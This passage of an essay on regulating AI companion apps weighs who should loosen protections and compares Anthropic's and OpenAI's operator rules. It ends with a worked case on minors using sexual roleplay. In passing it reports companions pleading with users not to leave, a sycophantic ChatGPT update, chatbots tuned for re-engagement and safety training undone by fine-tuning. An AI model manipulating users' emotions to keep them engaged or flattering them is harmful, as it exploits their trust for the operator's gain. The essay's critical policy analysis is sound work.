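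The new protections will cause abrupt changes. On January 1, 2027, a general assistant that minors in New York confide in may stop remembering them or asking how they feel. In July, many companions used by children in California will have their memory switched off by default. Operators had about two months to prepare for the New York law and nearly ten for the main Californian duties, but neither law requires them to use any of that time to prepare children for the changes.

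## Who should be able to loosen or remove a protection?

American law still leaves most decisions about an adult's AI companion to the operator. Whether anyone else should make them depends partly on how many people a decision affects. An adult who turns off a content filter changes only their own account, while an operator that turns it off changes every account, including those of children who gave a false age.

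### The case for and against each holder

Users have the best claim to decide about their own accounts, because they live with the result and know things nobody else does. Only the user can say whether a nightly conversation is replacing friends or getting them through a divorce. The rape survivor who complained about her Replika's advances later valued sexual roleplay with it, and a ban meant to protect people like her would have taken that away. Such a ban is paternalistic because it limits people's choices for their own good without their consent.

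The main argument against letting users loosen or remove protections themselves is that their attachment to the companion may influence the choice. Attachment alone can't disqualify them, because the law lets people marry and lend money while in love. But in a companion app, a company that profits from the user's choice also controls how the companion behaves. A user deciding whether to lift a spending limit may be talking to a companion that the operator has tuned to welcome purchases.

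Operators see problems first and can act within hours. They also have to correct protections that misfire, as when Replika's filter blocked ordinary conversation. If a regulator had to approve every correction, users would live with the mistakes for months. But operators' revenue depends on these decisions, and the companies in the lawsuits mostly added protections under outside pressure.

A model developer can set binding rules for every app that runs on its model, in every country. It usually understands the model better than the operators do, and it depends less on any one app's income. But nobody elected it, and people who use another company's app have no say in the developer's rules. The developer also has its own commercial interests. Developers commonly charge operators by the amount of text a model processes, so they too earn more from longer conversations, and some run their own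 chatbots.

The state can bind every operator within its borders, including an app's new owner, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. Voters can remove the people who made the rules, and courts can review them. But the state is slow. Adam Raine died in 2025, and most of the duties in the Californian law named after him begin in July 2027. The state can also be heavy-handed, as the Garante was when it closed Replika to every adult in Italy because the app didn't keep children out.

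Who should be able to loosen a protection therefore depends on the protection. An adult should be able to loosen one, such as a filter on sexual language, if it guards only that adult and they can see its effects. Users shouldn't decide whether an app needs age checks, because those guard other people. They also can't consent to hidden tuning.

### What developers forbid operators to do

Anthropic limits what operators can do with its Claude models through both training and contract. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company tries to train into Claude. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but is not supposed to turn it against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk. It should also not manipulate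 users against their interests by inventing urgency, exploiting their emotions or threatening them. A companion that begged a user not to log off would come close to breaking that rule. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

The contract also covers the rest of the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans erotic chats and products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. Consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the app's interface. Anthropic may give operators that serve minors a child-safety prompt (standing instructions for the model), but it warns that such measures can fail. If an operator breaks the rules, Anthropic can warn it, slow its service, or cut it off.

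Anthropic's ban on manipulation is wider than the EU's because it has no harm threshold. But a user can only report a manipulative companion to Anthropic, and can't make the company act. The most severe penalty, losing access to the model, could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because an operator that is suddenly cut off has to change or close every companion that runs on the model.

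OpenAI gives operators more freedom. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, calls operators "developers". The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who sets the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Operator, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI; the operator |
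| User | User, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI; the operator; the user |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Operator or user, even by implication |

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking essentially the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and operators can change, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where it thinks people need protection.

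A user-level default is weak protection against the operator, who can override it with an explicit instruction. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that such an instruction also outranks anything the model has inferred about the user. Suppose a companion's memory shows that a user is trying to get to bed by midnight, but she has never told it to stop talking then. If the operator has told the model to keep evening conversations going, that instruction takes precedence unless one of OpenAI's firm limits forbids it. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy", but an operator could argue that a friendly question at bedtime neither manipulates the user nor undermines her autonomy.

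In the 2025 version, OpenAI also made some promises only for its own consumer products, including easy access to safety-critical information. It encouraged outside operators to follow them but did not require it, relying on competition to make operators with "overly restrictive rules" for users do worse. Competition may restrain operators that are too strict, but it does nothing about operators that are too loose, which is the more likely fault in a companion app.

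OpenAI has a serious reason for leaving so much to others. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic's ban on erotic chats is a judgment of this kind, and it applies to consenting adults in every app built on Claude. But an operator that wants to sell erotic roleplay can choose another model, so one developer's ban restricts adults less than a law would.

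Developers can also change their rules. Anthropic published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on October 8, five weeks before the new policy took effect. That gave operators time to adjust, but someone attached to a companion may not know which developer's rules apply to it.

### When no outsider can refuse

A developer's rules restrain an operator best when the two are separate companies. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, so no other company could suspend its access when it released the sycophantic update of April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. Meta is in the same position. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours regulation, cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

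A company in both roles can still restrain itself. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on self-harm and sexual content, and barred it from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) calls this an admission that OpenAI could switch off harmful features for adults but keeps them because they are profitable. That goes too far, since adults may want things unsuitable for a 14-year-old. But the teen version shows that technical difficulty can't explain every feature OpenAI leaves on. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the new version and found that it still did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. OpenAI then had to decide what to do about a fault in its own product.

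An operator can also avoid a developer's control by using an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't watch the conversations or cut off access. It can forbid certain uses in a licence, but to enforce it, the developer has to discover a breach and go to court. The operator can also undo the developer's safety training by training the model further, as happened to Meta's small model in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues.

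*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, rejects the idea that capable open models make the Spec irrelevant. The Spec does still matter for the many people who use OpenAI's models. But companion apps can do without the most capable models more easily than most products can, as Chai's results with small models suggest. An operator that dislikes a developer's rules can therefore switch to an open model with little harm to its business, and then only the law would still bind it.

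### Proposals for limiting the operator

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on both chatbot developers and the companies that deploy their models. Both would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it, and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half of those they made to the White House in 2023. A duty of care would apply regardless of which model an operator used. But the duty is vague, and operators might learn what counts as reasonable only after a court had ruled on an injury. The proposal also covers only minors, though legislators could extend a similar duty to adults.

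A duty of loyalty would go further. Lawyers and trustees owe one to the people they serve, and may not profit from those people's trust at their expense. A loyal operator could charge for a companion, but could not use what a user had confided to time a sales offer. A teasing goodbye would seldom breach a duty of care, because the short delay hardly injures the user. But it would be disloyal even if nobody were hurt, because the user had said they wanted to leave and the operator used their curiosity to keep them there for its own benefit.

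Opponents can fairly ask who decides what a user's interests are. A judge might consider any romance with a chatbot to be against the user's interests. Loyalty would be less paternalistic if courts measured it against what the user had asked for, such as an early night or a monthly budget. OpenAI takes a similar position in the new Model Spec. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model may help users reflect on a choice they might regret, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual view "as a decision the user has already made".

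A legislature could also list minimum protections that no operator may switch off. A protection belongs on the list if people would want it before they became attached, if it leaves the relationship mostly intact, and if users need it when they are least able to choose. Crisis referrals meet all three conditions, as does letting users leave without the companion pleading with them to stay. A ban on sexual content for adults fails the first condition because many adults want that content from the start. The list should be short, since a detailed one would soon be out of date and operators might treat it as their only duty to users.

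For other settings, adults could make the final decision, but only after a delay. British gambling sites do this with deposit limits, which customers can lower at once but must wait at least 24 hours to raise. In a companion app, someone who had set a one-hour limit could remove it, but the change would take effect two days later. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this gives the decision to the reflective self instead of the impulsive one. The delay would help someone who wanted to remove the limit during a bad night, but not someone who had been dependent on the companion for a year. The operator would also have to prevent the companion from encouraging the change while the user waited. Deleting the account should never involve a delay.

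Outside review of engagement experiments would address tuning that users can't see. University researchers generally need an ethics board's approval to test whether a chatbot's needy goodbye keeps people in a chat, while a company can run the same test on millions of customers without asking anyone. Reviewers could require the company to measure regret, lost sleep and spending as well as retention, and to stop the test if any of the first three rose. Companies run too many tests for outsiders to review them all, so review should cover only those that affect farewells, intimacy, crisis responses, cancellation or the training of reward models. Review need not be slow, since Jaime Banks got approval for her Soulmate study in about a day.

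Reviewers could not detect rare injuries without combining results from many tests. They would also have a reason to be lenient if the company chose and paid them.

The remaining proposals address the loss of a companion. They would require an operator to give notice before a major change, let users return to the old version for a stated period where that was safe, and let them export more than a transcript. A useful export would include the persona's definition and stored memories in a format a rival app could read, but not the model itself.

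An orderly closure also needs money, which a failing company doesn't have. Keeping every Character.AI companion running for a final month would cost about $6 million, judging by the company's computing costs in August 2026. To save that over two years, the company would need to set aside $250,000 a month, just under 5% of its August revenue. It would also have to place the money in a trust, or its creditors could claim it. A small operator might find this hard, and could instead promise a shorter period with limits on daily use.

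### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

Many of these proposals rest on the rule that an operator should be able to add a protection more easily than remove one. The rule corrects for a commercial incentive that mostly favours loosening. A mistaken loosening is also hard to undo once users have become attached to a companion and built relationships around the change.

Replika is a counterexample to the rule that tightening a protection needs no justification. People grieved when Luka tightened the app's content limits, and under that rule Luka would have had nothing to answer for. The rule also assumes that everyone can tell whether a change tightens or loosens protection. An age check protects children but may reduce adults' privacy, and an operator that moves its companions to a cheaper, blander model to save money can call that a safety measure.

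The rule works better if it separates permission from notice. An operator would need nobody's permission to tighten a protection. To loosen one for everybody, it would have to show an outside reviewer that the change was safe, and existing users would keep the stricter setting until they chose otherwise. The operator would have to announce either change in advance, so that users have time to say goodbye or move before a protection is tightened, and so that users and parents know when one they relied on is about to disappear.

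Emergencies need an exception. Suppose that *d* days' notice would spare attached users a total harm of *B*, and that the fault does a harm of *h* on each day the operator waits. Notice is worth the wait only if

*B* > *h* × *d*

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula helps in clear cases. If a chatbot is urging people to kill themselves, *h* is so large that the operator should act at once. If the operator is replacing an old model to save money, *h* is close to zero for users and weeks of notice are easy to justify. The operator can often reduce *h* by protecting the people in danger immediately, which leaves time to warn everyone else. Advance notice can also defeat some measures. For example, a child who hears that age checks are coming has time to borrow a parent's ID.

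Operators would be tempted to call every awkward change an emergency. To discourage this, the law could require them to explain the change to users on the same day, confine it to fixing the fault, and reverse it unless an outside body confirms it within 30 days. The 30-day limit would match the one on the Garante's urgent orders. Under such a rule, Luka would have had to explain in 2023 what the emergency was and why it required blocking adults who had asked for roleplay.

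### An intimate feature that reaches children

Imagine an app with 100,000 subscribers who pay $15 a month and use its sexual roleplay feature. The operator discovers that about 8,000 of them are minors. Many of the other 92,000 have had the same companion for years, and the feature is central to that relationship.

If users decide, each adult can keep or refuse the feature. But the minors can also keep it by continuing to claim that they are adults, and no adult's choice can prevent this.

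If the operator decides alone, it will compare costs. An age check that excluded every minor would cost it $120,000 a month. If a tenth of the adults also cancelled rather than prove their age, it would lose another $138,000. Each month of delay would then save it $258,000, about 17% of its monthly revenue from these subscribers. But if a newspaper finds out before the check is ready, the operator may panic and block everyone, which could cost it far more and would hurt the adults as well.

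A separate model developer could force the operator to act sooner. Anthropic's rules prohibit the feature, and Anthropic could suspend the operator on discovering it. But a developer that doesn't know users' ages can't remove only the minors. Suspension would take the whole companion from all 100,000 subscribers, and probably from people who had never used the feature. If the operator trained its own model or used an open-weight one, it would face no such threat and could keep delaying.

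A regulator could order the operator to stop within days, as the Garante did with Luka, but an order that broad would also cut off 92,000 adults. A law requiring age checks for sexual content would be more targeted, but it would have to be in force before the operator launched the feature, and somebody would have to test whether the checks worked.

Dividing the power would work better. The law would require the operator to keep minors out of sexual roleplay, and the operator would choose how. The operator would turn off sexual roleplay on every account the day it learned of the problem, leave the rest of the companion running, and keep the feature off until the user passed an age check. It would tell users why the feature was off and how to get it back. Adults who passed the check would decide whether to turn it back on, and an outside reviewer would confirm that the check worked.

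Even a good age check would make mistakes. One that estimated age from a face, caught 95% of the minors and wrongly rejected 4% of the adults would stop 7,600 minors, miss 400 and reject 3,680 adults. Those adults would need another way to prove their age, preferably one that didn't link their legal name to their conversations. Some of the minors it stopped would be attached to their companions. The operator would owe them an explanation and access to human support, and could let them keep a companion without the sexual content where the law allowed it.

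This plan depends on having an age check ready. If the operator needed six weeks to build one, it would have to either leave 8,000 minors exposed for that time or pause the feature for 92,000 adults as well. It should pause the feature, because sexual conversations can seriously harm children and the adults will get the feature back. The adults would still have good reason to be angry that the operator sold them the feature before it could keep children out.
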